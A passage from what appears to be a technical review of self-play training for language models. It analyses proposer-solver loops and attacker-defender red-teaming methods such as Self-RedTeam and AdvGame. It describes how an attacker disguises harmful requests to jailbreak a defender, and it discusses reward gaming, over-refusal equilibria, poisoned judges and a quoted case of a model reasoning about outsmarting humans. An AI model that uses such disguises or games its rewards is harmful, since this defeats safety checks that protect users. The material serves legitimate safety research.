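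The gap also shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeated the procedure on school mathematics, for models of both 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the models did not identify some rare correct answers as correct, so training removed them. Part of the first-round improvement in the two smaller models came from learning the required answer format rather than from better reasoning.

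### Models that set their own tasks

Some researchers have dropped the reference answers altogether. In proposer-solver training, one role writes problems and the other solves them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a single model for both roles, and gave it one example to start from: a program that returns whatever input it receives. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The proposer looks at a few earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input.
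2. Python runs the program twice. The task is valid if the program finishes without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output both times.
3. The solver sees part of the task and supplies what is missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.
4. Python checks the answer, and reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

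The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If $\bar s$ is its average success rate over several attempts at a task, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar s=0 \text{ or } \bar s=1\\ 1-\bar s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The proposer gets a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one it gets right seven times. Impossible and trivial tasks get no reward, which encourages the proposer to make its tasks harder as the solver improves.

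The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model already specialised in programming, rose from 40.2 to 50.4 across coding and mathematics tests. The best competing model, which had trained on 57,000 external mathematics problems, averaged 48.6. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had practised only on code. The model therefore improved on tasks its training didn't cover, at least for problems with definite answers. Three of the four competitors that trained on mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics, between 41.6 and 45.8.

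The gains also depended on the starting model. A 14-billion-parameter coding model gained 13.2 points, while a 3-billion-parameter one gained 5.7. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on ready-made mathematics problems. Much of what self-play used evidently came from pretraining.

Absolute Zero uses almost no seed data, but it gets outside information by running Python programs, whose results may differ from what the model would have predicted. The ceiling argument doesn't apply to a loop like this. SPIN has no comparable source of outside information.

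R-Zero, a related method, works without an interpreter. As Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe it in *R-Diverse*, a proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language and a solver answers each one several times, with the most common answer treated as correct. The proposer's reward is highest when half the answers agree, and the solver is rewarded for matching the majority. This is the majority-vote procedure from above, except that the model also writes the questions. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Li and colleagues found that R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, but that the score fell back to 42.9 by the fifth.

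### Filtering tasks and rewarding answers

Most attempts to keep such loops from collapsing have changed the rewards. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of tasks allowed into the training data matters more.

One study trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs that it wrote itself. The solver was rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts at the same task. The proposer was rewarded for difficulty, measured against either the true output or the output it had claimed. An optional filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The study repeated the whole experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer. Before training, the model scored about 14% on the Python test and 53% on the artificial-language test.

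| Filter | Proposer measured against | Solver rewarded for | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Its own claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
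| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, a solver that was never rewarded for correct answers performed almost as well as one that was. Some of its improvement from 14% may have come from learning the answer format, as in the experiments by Song and colleagues, but probably not all of it. This is good evidence that a model can improve a lot by more reliably applying what it already knows.

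Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer in every attempt. Within about 200 steps, its agreement was nearly perfect but its accuracy was close to zero. Solvers rewarded for the true output failed in Python because the proposer began to write programs whose output varied from run to run, which made the "true" output partly random.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter is enough for stability under every reward they tried, and that no reward is enough without it. The second claim is too strong. In the artificial language, where outputs can't vary, solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting score without any filter, so they learned little but didn't collapse. The filter also depends on the truth, because it runs the program to establish that a question has a definite answer, even if the solver never receives that answer.

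Their most surprising claim is that a proposer with access to true outputs can speed up the collapse. When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the filter was off, training collapsed in fewer steps with such a proposer than with one that relied on its own claims. They suggest that the better-informed proposer wrote cleaner programs, which the solver could agree on more easily. The claim rests mainly on comparing two Python runs that both ended near zero. In the artificial language, the run with the better-informed proposer finished at 38% and the other at 18%, which suggests the opposite.

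Pu and colleagues also let some invalid tasks through the filter, using the pairing in which neither role had access to true outputs. Letting in 5% of the invalid tasks hardly changed test accuracy, but agreement on the training tasks was already diverging from correctness. The model still scored 65% on the Python test when 20% were let in, but only 0.4% at 40%. At that point, a broader average over several tests was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value, so it did not reveal that the model had completely failed at the task it was practising.

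### Running out of new questions

Even with a perfect filter, the model's learning slowed and then stopped. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs qualified for the training pool, which Pu and colleagues attributed to a shortage of tasks at the right level of difficulty.

Li and colleagues found a similar shortage in R-Zero. The method penalises similar wording among questions in the same batch, but the proposer can reuse a question from an earlier round, or change a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. GPT-4o classified 71% of new questions as equivalent to earlier ones at first, and 84% later.

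R-Diverse keeps a memory of past questions and penalizes the proposer for writing new ones that resemble them. To compare questions, a separate model turns each into a short program with the names removed, so that two puzzles with the same solution look alike. R-Diverse also draws about 30% of the solver's training data from earlier rounds. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%, and the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose for five rounds, to 52.6. Removing the memory penalty lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the program-based comparison lowered it by 2.1. Majority votes still determined which answers counted as correct, so greater variety alone kept the scores improving for longer, though five rounds is a short test.

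Wang and colleagues, the team behind the information bound, ran loops for 15 rounds and measured how much new material each round contained. They train a small language model on the previous round's questions and answers, then check how badly it predicts the new ones compared with the old. With $D_t$ as the data of round $t$ and a perfectly trained small model, this "learnable information gain" is

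$$C_t=\mathrm{KL}(D_t\,\|\,D_{t-1})+H(D_t)-H(D_{t-1})$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. If two rounds have the same distribution, $C_t$ is zero. But the measure takes no account of truth, so a round of fresh nonsense would score well. A low value is a good reason to stop training, and a high one isn't much of a reason to continue.

In their main run, $C_t$ reached zero in round 3 and accuracy peaked in round 4. The table shows the later results on 500 test problems, with eight attempts at each.

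| Round | Accuracy per attempt | At least one of eight right | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The model had lost the ability to solve some problems at all, which is worse than merely failing to improve. The information bound doesn't predict this, since it allows knowledge to stay level forever. SPIN and Absolute Zero also rose, levelled off and declined over 15 rounds, even though one has reference answers and the other has Python. (The paper is unclear about the run in the table. It describes the run as R-Zero with its original settings, which use majority votes, but also says that it compared answers with true ones. If so, true answers didn't prevent the decline.)

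Wang and colleagues propose ATRI, a method that gives more weight to unfamiliar material and stops once $C_t$ has stayed low for two rounds. They compared it with earlier methods on the same seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Source of the "correct" answer | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-play | None | 42.6 | 49.3 |
| SPIN | Reference answers | 45.3 | 51.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.5 | 52.7 |
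| R-Zero | Majority vote | 48.9 | 54.7 |
| R-Diverse | Majority vote | 52.6 | 56.5 |
| ATRI | Majority vote | 53.6 | 58.9 |

The three methods that use votes practise on mathematics, which the benchmarks test, while Absolute Zero practises on code, so this comparison doesn't show that majority votes are a better guide than Python. Most of ATRI's advantage came from stopping the loop in time. Adding questions from public mathematics collections after the loop had stopped brought the smaller model to 55.7. The model had to work out the answers itself, so outside questions can help even without solutions.

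Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, studied how much a proposer's questions depend on its seed data. They had models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds of request these contained. Without seed examples, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 produced the equivalent of about 12 and 11 kinds, respectively. A collection of 175 seed requests contained 20, and prompting with the whole collection produced 29. A proposer can thus produce more variety than its seed data contains, but it needs varied seeds to do so. The experiment didn't test whether training on the extra variety improves a model.

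### From checkable tasks to preferences

Yu and colleagues also surveyed the field and found that self-play research is concentrated on tasks with answers a program can check. Preferences have no such check, so the results above provide only limited evidence about them.

Running a program twice shows whether a question about its output has a definite answer. No such test exists for whether a condolence letter is too familiar, or how frankly to answer someone who asks if their novel is good. The obvious substitute is to ask the model several times and treat the majority answer as correct, but this kind of reward failed without a filter in the experiments by Pu and colleagues.

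Majority votes would also strengthen whatever bias the model has. If it picks the more flattering of two replies in 60% of its verdicts, the majority of 101 verdicts will favour the more flattering reply about 98% of the time. The same effect helps in mathematics, where the most common answer is often right. Nobody has shown that a model's most common opinion about what people want is also often right, and this can't be tested in a closed loop, which receives no new human judgments.

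Some human preferences are easier to check than to satisfy. For example, a model can check fairly easily whether its draft reveals a customer's address, even if the request came with a persuasive story. Given a written rule against revealing addresses, the model could practise on requests that no reference answer covers and become more reliable than the people who wrote the reference answers. Someone still has to supply the rule, but one rule can replace a great many labels.

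Written criteria seem to help models judge. Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without a list of criteria and from 64% to 84% with one. Even with criteria, a self-play judge like these would be wrong in at least 16% of such cases, and training would reward the model for producing responses that the judge wrongly prefers.

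The same paper warns that self-play could amplify other faults. The loop may replay and reinforce poisoned data, and an attacker who controls the judge could reward unsafe answers. Rewarding only final answers also leaves the reasoning unsupervised. Zhao and colleagues reported that their Llama model occasionally produced alarming reasoning, and Yu and colleagues quote an example in which the stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". These warnings rest on argument and earlier work, and a single example doesn't show that self-play caused the problem or made it more common. But a checker that tests only the output of code would still give such a model full reward for a correct answer.

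The ceiling argument is therefore stronger for preferences than for code. Self-play can plausibly make a model more consistent in following preferences that it has already learned or that someone has written down. If the model has learned those preferences incorrectly, more rounds will probably entrench the mistake unless a person or a better-informed judge corrects it.

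## How does attacker-defender self-play train a model to resist attacks?

SPIN trains a model only on the prompts in its dataset, so it can't prepare the model for kinds of requests missing from it. Attacker-defender self-play addresses this with an attacker that keeps writing new prompts for the defender to train on, while a judge scores the answers.

The method grew out of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces automated red-teaming to a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another but did not train the defender. Later schemes trained both, but *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of them, including the 2024 method MART, used attackers that were partly fixed or worked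 offline. Such attacks become outdated, as preference labels do, because they target an earlier version of the defender. Newer methods train both sides together, so that each new attack targets the current defender.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles. A round goes like this:

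1. A program draws a seed prompt from a fixed set of 26,000. Half are harmful requests, such as one for a program that deletes government files. The other half are harmless but similar in form, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.
2. The model, under the attacker's instructions, rewrites the seed. It should make a harmful request harder to recognise without changing its aim, and make a harmless request look suspicious while keeping it innocent.
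3. The same model, under the defender's instructions, answers the rewritten prompt.
4. The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. A program turns the labels into a reward for each role, and reinforcement learning updates the model.

As both attacker and defender, the model writes out its reasoning before giving its prompt or answer. Neither the opponent nor the judge sees this reasoning. If the defender could read the attacker's plan, the attacker could not disguise its prompt.

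Half of the seeds skip the second step and go to the defender unchanged. The defender therefore trains on equal numbers of plain harmful, rewritten harmful, plain harmless and rewritten harmless prompts, as long as each rewrite stays harmful or harmless like its seed.

### What the rewards encourage

The defender's reward for each exchange has two parts. It gains $r_{\text{harm}}$ for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains $r_{\text{refusal}}$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. With both values set to 1, the main cases are:

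| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender's answer | Harm part | Refusal part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Replies safely without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Complies harmfully | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Answers harmlessly | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The method needs harmless seeds because, if every prompt were harmful, a defender could earn the maximum reward of 2 each time by always refusing, without learning to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In an even mix, always refusing earns only 1 on average, while a defender that tells the two kinds apart earns 2. The proportion also matters. With 90% harmful prompts, always refusing would earn 1.8 on average, and learning to answer the other 10% would add only 0.2.

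The rewards also determine how cautious the defender should be when it can't tell whether a prompt is harmful. Suppose a prompt has probability $p$ of being harmful, and the defender must either refuse or answer in full. Refusing earns $2p$ on average, and answering earns $2(1-p)-2p=2-4p$, so refusing is better when $p$ is above one third. A developer who wanted a more cautious model could raise $r_{\text{harm}}$ relative to $r_{\text{refusal}}$.

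The attacker's reward from the exchange is the exact opposite of the defender's, so it wins by getting either a harmful answer or an unnecessary refusal. It also gains a bonus if the judge puts the rewritten prompt in the same category as the seed, and pays a penalty otherwise. Without this rule, the attacker could turn harmless seeds into harmful prompts and upset the mix. (Both roles also get a small incentive to keep to the required format.)

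The bonus has a side effect on which disguises the attacker learns. Suppose it is also worth 1. If the judge labels a rewritten request harmful and the defender complies, the attacker's reward is $2+1=3$. If the defender refuses, the reward is $-2+1=-1$. If the disguise makes the judge label the prompt harmless and the defender gives a harmful answer, the exchange is worth 0 and the penalty brings the reward to $0-1=-1$. The attacker therefore gets the same reward for deceiving both the judge and the defender as for a failed attack, so the defender gets most of its practice on disguises that the judge can see through.

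### Updating one model in two roles

Reinforcement learning makes a piece of text more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. For a token at position $t$ in the text of role $P$, Self-RedTeam starts from

$$A_{P,t}=R_P-\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}$$

where $R_P$ is the role's total reward and the probabilities also depend on the role's instructions and prompt. The sum is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, here with $\beta=0.01$. The program then subtracts the average of $A$ and divides by its standard deviation, separately for attacker and defender. The result is called the normalised advantage.

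Liu and colleagues found this separation critical. Suppose that, in four exchanges with harmful prompts, the defender refuses three times and complies once. Ignoring the smaller terms, the attacker's rewards are $-2,-2,-2$ and $+2$, with an average of $-1$ and a standard deviation of 1.73. Its normalised advantages are $-0.58$ for each failure and $+1.73$ for the success, so the success counts three times as much as each failure. The defender's advantages have the opposite signs, so it learns most from its one mistake.

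If the program pooled the two roles' rewards, the average would be 0 and the standard deviation 2. Every advantage would then be $+1$ or $-1$, and the successful attack would get no extra weight. Most of the attacker's text would also have a negative advantage simply because the defender was winning.

The attacker and defender share parameters, and each update uses the sum of their losses. Training ran for 200 steps and took two to four hours on four H200 GPUs. Since the game's rewards don't distinguish a good harmless answer from a poor one, Liu and colleagues also mixed in SFT on 30,000 of the starting model's own answers, which helped preserve its conversational ability.

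### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simpler game. In this game, an unsafe answer earns the defender $-1$, a refusal earns 0, and other safe answers earn between 0 and 1. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so the game is zero-sum. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The theorem is that at any such equilibrium, the defender's expected reward is at least zero on every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends.

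To prove it, let $v$ be the defender's average reward at equilibrium. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would earn 0 whatever the attacker sent. Switching can't improve on an equilibrium strategy, so $v\ge0$. The attacker, for its part, could switch to sending one particular prompt $x$ every time. This can't push the defender's average below $v$, or the attacker would gain by it. Therefore

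$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;\ge\;v\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every prompt }x$$

The attacker's freedom to choose any prompt is what turns a statement about the average into one about every prompt.

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that every answer is safe holds if the defender always answers a given prompt in the same way, but language models draw their answers at random. A defender that gave an excellent answer half the time and an unsafe one otherwise would average a reward of 0, which is consistent with the theorem. For models that answer at random, the theorem rules out unsafe answers completely only on prompts where no safe answer earns more reward than a refusal.

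Wen and colleagues get a stronger result from a stricter condition, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender's strategy to be the best possible for each prompt separately, even for prompts that never come up. Such a defender never gives an unsafe answer, because it could do better by refusing. This argument doesn't involve the attacker, so the result holds for any defender that has found the best response to every possible prompt, however it was trained, though finding those responses is the hard part.

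### Does equilibrium make the defender useful?

A defender at equilibrium can be safe but completely useless. For example, the attacker might send only plainly harmful prompts while the defender refuses everything, even a request for a cake recipe. This is a Nash equilibrium because the defender can't score above 0 against those prompts, and the attacker can't do better by sending different ones. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Reflections and Fragments* that always refusing is an optimal strategy in a game that scores only safety.

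If refusing earned 1, the maximum reward, the theorem would rule out every unsafe answer, but the defender would have no incentive to help. If refusing earns 0, helpful answers can earn more, but the guarantee is looser. The proof also works for values other than 0, as long as refusing earns a dependable amount on every prompt.

Self-RedTeam's actual rewards don't meet that condition very well. With the values above, refusing earns 2 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one, so refusing everything guarantees only 0. A defender averaging 0 could comply with a harmful prompt half the time. It could also give harmful answers to prompts that the judge labelled harmless, because those answers earn 0 too. Liu and colleagues treat the format and faithfulness rewards as constraints and argue that the theorem then applies unchanged, but this doesn't solve either problem.

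A better comparison is with an ideal defender that refuses every prompt the judge labels harmful and gives a harmless answer to every other prompt. It earns the maximum of 2 on every prompt, so the equilibrium value must also be 2. By the second half of the proof, the equilibrium defender must then earn 2 on every prompt the attacker could send, so it too refuses everything labelled harmful and answers everything else harmlessly.

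This conclusion covers over-refusal as well as safety, but it requires a much stronger assumption. Almost any network can learn to refuse everything. Here the network must also be able to reproduce the judge's labels for every prompt and find a harmless answer wherever those labels require one.

### Can training reach the equilibrium?

Nothing in the theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Even very simple games can move away from one. Suppose the attacker chooses a number $a$, the defender chooses $b$, and the defender's reward is $ab$. The only equilibrium is $a=b=0$. If both players follow their gradients at once with step size $\eta$, the new values are $a-\eta b$ and $b+\eta a$, and

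$$(a-\eta b)^2+(b+\eta a)^2=(1+\eta^2)(a^2+b^2)$$

Each step takes the players further from the equilibrium, so they spiral outwards even though each is improving its response to the other.

In language models, a similar problem can arise when the attacker favours one kind of disguise. The defender learns to resist it but may lose its resistance to others, which the attacker can then exploit again. *DACE* (2026) describes attackers that settle on a few successful approaches and defenders that forget earlier attacks. It measures forgetting as the average rise in the attack success rate on old prompts. To counter these problems, it rewards the attacker for varied strategies and keeps old attacks in the defender's training data.

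### Which attacks can the attacker find?

The proof lets the attacker switch to any prompt at all, but the penalty for drifting from the starting model makes some prompts very expensive. If the starting attacker writes $x$ with probability $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$, then always sending $x$ costs $\beta\log(1/p_{\text{ref}}(x))$. Adding this penalty to the theorem's game weakens the guarantee to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;\ge\;v-\beta\log\frac{1}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

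One specific paragraph could easily have a probability of $e^{-100}$. With $\beta=0.01$, the penalty is then 1, and if $v=0$ the bound is $-1$, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee is more useful for whole categories of prompt. If the starting attacker writes a certain kind of prompt 1% of the time, the penalty for sending only that kind is less than 0.05. The defender must therefore do nearly as well on average across that category, though not on every prompt in it. (The defender's own drift penalty can also lower $v$ slightly below zero.)

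The penalty also keeps the attacker writing readable text. Some attacks on language models use strings of apparently meaningless characters, which a search program finds by trial and error. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) intentionally excludes these attacks and suggests that filters for improbable text can catch them.

Attacks spread over a conversation are harder to defend against. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, but someone can split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender that sees only the latest message can't handle all such cases. Suppose the same question is useful to answer in one conversation but completes a harmful plan in another. A defender that sees only the question must treat both cases alike, so to be completely safe it must always refuse, which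 fails the innocent user. Remembering any fixed number of recent messages doesn't solve the problem in general, because the message that reveals the harmful plan may have come earlier.

The theorem also defines safety by the judge's verdict. If the judge wrongly approves an unsafe answer, the defender can keep giving that answer at equilibrium, and the attacker gets no reward for exposing it.

### Does the attacker win if the defender writes gibberish?

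Paulus and colleagues argue that attacker-defender self-play shouldn't be set up as a zero-sum game, because the two sides' aims aren't exactly opposed. The attacker tries to get a harmful request answered, while the defender should avoid answering it but still write something sensible. If the attacker's reward is simply the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is useless to a real attacker.

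Their own method, AdvGame, trains the defender to deflect harmful requests, which means engaging with the user and offering safe, related information. A bare refusal counts as a weak deflection. Suppose a judge scored answers to a harmful request for deflection and for compliance, each out of 10:

| Answer to a harmful request | Deflection | Compliance | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, AdvGame |
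|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers safe, related information | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the harmful information | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In the zero-sum game, the attacker earns the same reward for getting gibberish out of the defender as for getting harmful information. On harmful requests, AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies, so gibberish earns it nothing. On harmless requests the criteria are swapped, so the defender is rewarded for complying and the attacker is rewarded when the defender deflects. The attacker therefore gains by making the defender mistake harmful requests for harmless ones, or harmless requests for harmful ones.

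The objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam, which uses different scores. A classifier would probably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. Gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt would then earn both players 0, which is more than the attacker gets for a refusal but less than it gets for a harmful answer. In reply to a harmless prompt, gibberish would earn the defender the full 2 points. The more serious weakness is therefore that the defender's reward doesn't require a useful answer, which is one reason to add SFT.

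Bullwinkel and colleagues have another way to stop the attacker from winning with gibberish. Their judge gives an attack a high score only if the answer is on topic and either harmful or detailed. But on harmful requests the defender earns 1 minus that score, so a gibberish answer earns it nearly the full reward. They had to add a rule that cancels the defender's reward if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script. Their experience supports the case against zero-sum rewards, which can't make gibberish bad for both players because a penalty for one is a reward for the other.

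### One round of AdvGame

AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in its training steps:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed prompt, and a judge checks that each keeps the seed's meaning.
2. The defender writes two answers to each faithful version.
3. A judge picks the better answer in each pair, by deflection for a harmful seed and by compliance for a harmless one.
4. The judge then compares the two versions of the prompt by the opposite criterion, using the winning answer to each. A version that changed the seed's meaning loses to one that kept it.
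5. A loss like DPO's updates the attacker on the pair of prompts and the defender on the pairs of answers.

Because the fourth step uses the winning answers, the attacker trains against a slightly better defender than the current one. The models that write the prompts and answers are moving averages of recent versions, which makes training steadier.

AdvGame thus needs preference labels, but a model supplies them during training. Its judge compares answers in light of the original seed, whereas Self-RedTeam classifies the rewritten prompt. AdvGame's attacker can therefore earn a reward for disguising a request so that a judge shown only the rewritten prompt would miss its purpose. This seems to be an advantage for learning to recognise subtle attacks, provided the other judge can still tell that the rewrite is faithful.

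But this makes the defender's task harder, because harmful and harmless seeds may lead to the same rewritten prompt, and the defender doesn't see which seed it came from. Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has a unique equilibrium, but the ideal defender in their proof knows the seed and its category, while the real one has to infer them from the prompt.

At least part of the safety argument still holds without zero-sum rewards. If we ignore the drift penalty, then at equilibrium no faithful version of a harmful seed can get more compliance, on average, than the versions the attacker already sends, because otherwise the attacker would switch. So if the defender fully deflects the versions it is sent, it must fully deflect all the other faithful versions too. The argument requires an attacker that always prefers a harmful answer when it can get one, but the attacker doesn't have to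 benefit from everything that is bad for the defender.

### Should both players share one model?

One reason Liu and colleagues give for using a single model is that a second would roughly double the memory needed or require the program to keep moving parameters in and out of memory. Their self-play without SFT needed no more GPU memory than training the defender on fixed attacks. It took about 45% longer, largely because it had 50% more examples to process. AdvGame used 16 H200 GPUs for up to 48 hours, although its larger judge models also add to the computation.

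Their other reason is that a model attacking itself can find its own blind spots, whereas a defender trained against an outside attacker may adapt too closely to that attacker's methods. This is plausible, but two separate copies of the same model would start with the same blind spots. An attacker and a defender with the same parameters may also overlook the same things.

Paulus and colleagues object that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted in the right way is necessarily unsafe as a defender. This is a little too strong, since writing a harmful request is usually less dangerous than answering it. Still, anyone who obtains a model trained by Self-RedTeam may be able to use it to attack other models. To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring the model with classifiers and controlling who can download it. If the attacker and defender are separate models,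 a developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private.

Sharing parameters between the two roles can also interfere with learning. Wen and colleagues argue that the roles push the parameters in opposite directions. Behavior also seems to carry over from one role to the other, although different instructions could in principle keep them apart. When Liu and colleagues sampled attacks from their Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct runs, the attacker had refused in about 25% of cases, compared with around 0.1% for the Qwen models.

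Attackers that don't share a model with the defender can refuse too. Wen and colleagues found that an untrained Llama model often refused to write attacks, so they first trained their attacker on examples. Paulus and colleagues used a version of Llama with its refusals removed. Both remedies are riskier with a shared model, because making the attacker more willing to write harmful requests may also make the defender more willing to answer them.

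The theorem also assumes that each player can change its strategy while the other's stays fixed. When one model plays both roles, any update for one role may change the other, so training could settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium.

The attacker and defender can also share only part of a model. La Malfa and colleagues keep one large model frozen and train a small set of additional parameters for each role, which saves memory while keeping the roles' updates separate. *GPT-Red* (2026) instead trains an attacker against a group of different defenders.

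The choice of models is independent of the choice of rewards, as the main methods show:

| Method | Models | Attacker's main reward | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One, shared | Opposite of the defender's | Both roles together |
| AdvGame | Two | Compliance with harmful requests, deflection of harmless ones | Both models together |
| MAGIC, by Wen and colleagues | Two | Opposite of the defender's | In turns |
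| AdvGRPO, by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Two | Harmful or detailed answers to harmful requests | In turns |

Even the AdvGame variant that Paulus and colleagues describe as closest to Self-RedTeam uses both separate models and swapped rewards, so comparing it with Self-RedTeam can't show which change matters. Switching AdvGame to zero-sum rewards while keeping its two models and its judge would test the gibberish argument directly.

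## Does a learning attacker make the defender more robust than fixed attacks do?

A learning attacker probably makes the defender somewhat more robust than fixed attacks do, but most of the improvement from these methods doesn't depend on the attacker learning. Training against a learning attacker gives the model more safety training, exposes it to disguised harmful requests, and improves the disguises as the defender improves. Only the last of these effects is specific to self-play. A fair test therefore compares a learning attacker with a frozen one that rewrites the same seed requests but never gets better at it. Most studies instead compare the finished defender with the original model, which combines all three effects.

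### Self-play against training on plain requests

Liu and colleagues made the comparison fairer by training a "defender-only" model alongside Self-RedTeam, on the same seeds and with the same kind of reward but no attacker. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-14B, in percent. The first four columns are success rates for ready-made attacks. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised with tricks collected from real users' chats. The HarmBench attacks come from 15 methods, run earlier against other models, and DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts tell the model to play a character without rules. The fifth column is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts that the model answers. The last is AlpacaEval, which measures how often a language model acting as judge prefers the tested model's answers to GPT-4o's.

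| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.9 | 74.2 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender-only | 9.4 | 51.4 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Defender-only with SFT | 12.2 | 50.5 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play with SFT | 8.0 | 37.2 | 6.4 | 10.6 | 96.9 | 38.1 |
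| Self-play without written reasoning | 4.7 | 30.8 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 94.8 | 37.7 |

With SFT, the defender-only model accounts for a little over half of the total drop on WildGuardTest, nearly two thirds on WildJailbreak, and all of it on DAN. Self-play adds a real improvement on the three tests other than DAN.

It is less clear that the defender became more robust because the attacker learned. Liu and colleagues describe the control as training against static attacks, but their account of the data implies that the control was trained only on the plain seed requests. A frozen attacker would at least have disguised those requests. So the comparison can't separate the benefit of an improving attacker from the benefit of training on any disguised requests.

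The safety improvement of up to 95% reported in the paper's abstract is also less impressive than it looks. It seems to refer to plain harmful requests put to Llama-3.1-8B, where the attack success rate on WildGuardTest fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Defender-only training with SFT also reached 0.3%.

SFT restored the conversational ability that both kinds of training had damaged, but attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 27.2% to 37.2%. The loss of conversational ability seems to come from training the model to write out its reasoning in a fixed format, because self-play without written reasoning preserved the model's AlpacaEval score with no SFT. For this model, self-play without written reasoning also resisted all four kinds of attack better than the recommended version, and its answer rate on harmless prompts was only two percentage points lower.

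### The advantage is mostly on one benchmark

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other models. The table gives attack success rates for the versions with SFT.

| Starting model | WildJailbreak: original | Defender-only | Self-play | HarmBench: original | Defender-only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 26.5 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 27.8 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
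| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 25.9 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 99.1 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 65.4 | 26.0 | 22.1 |

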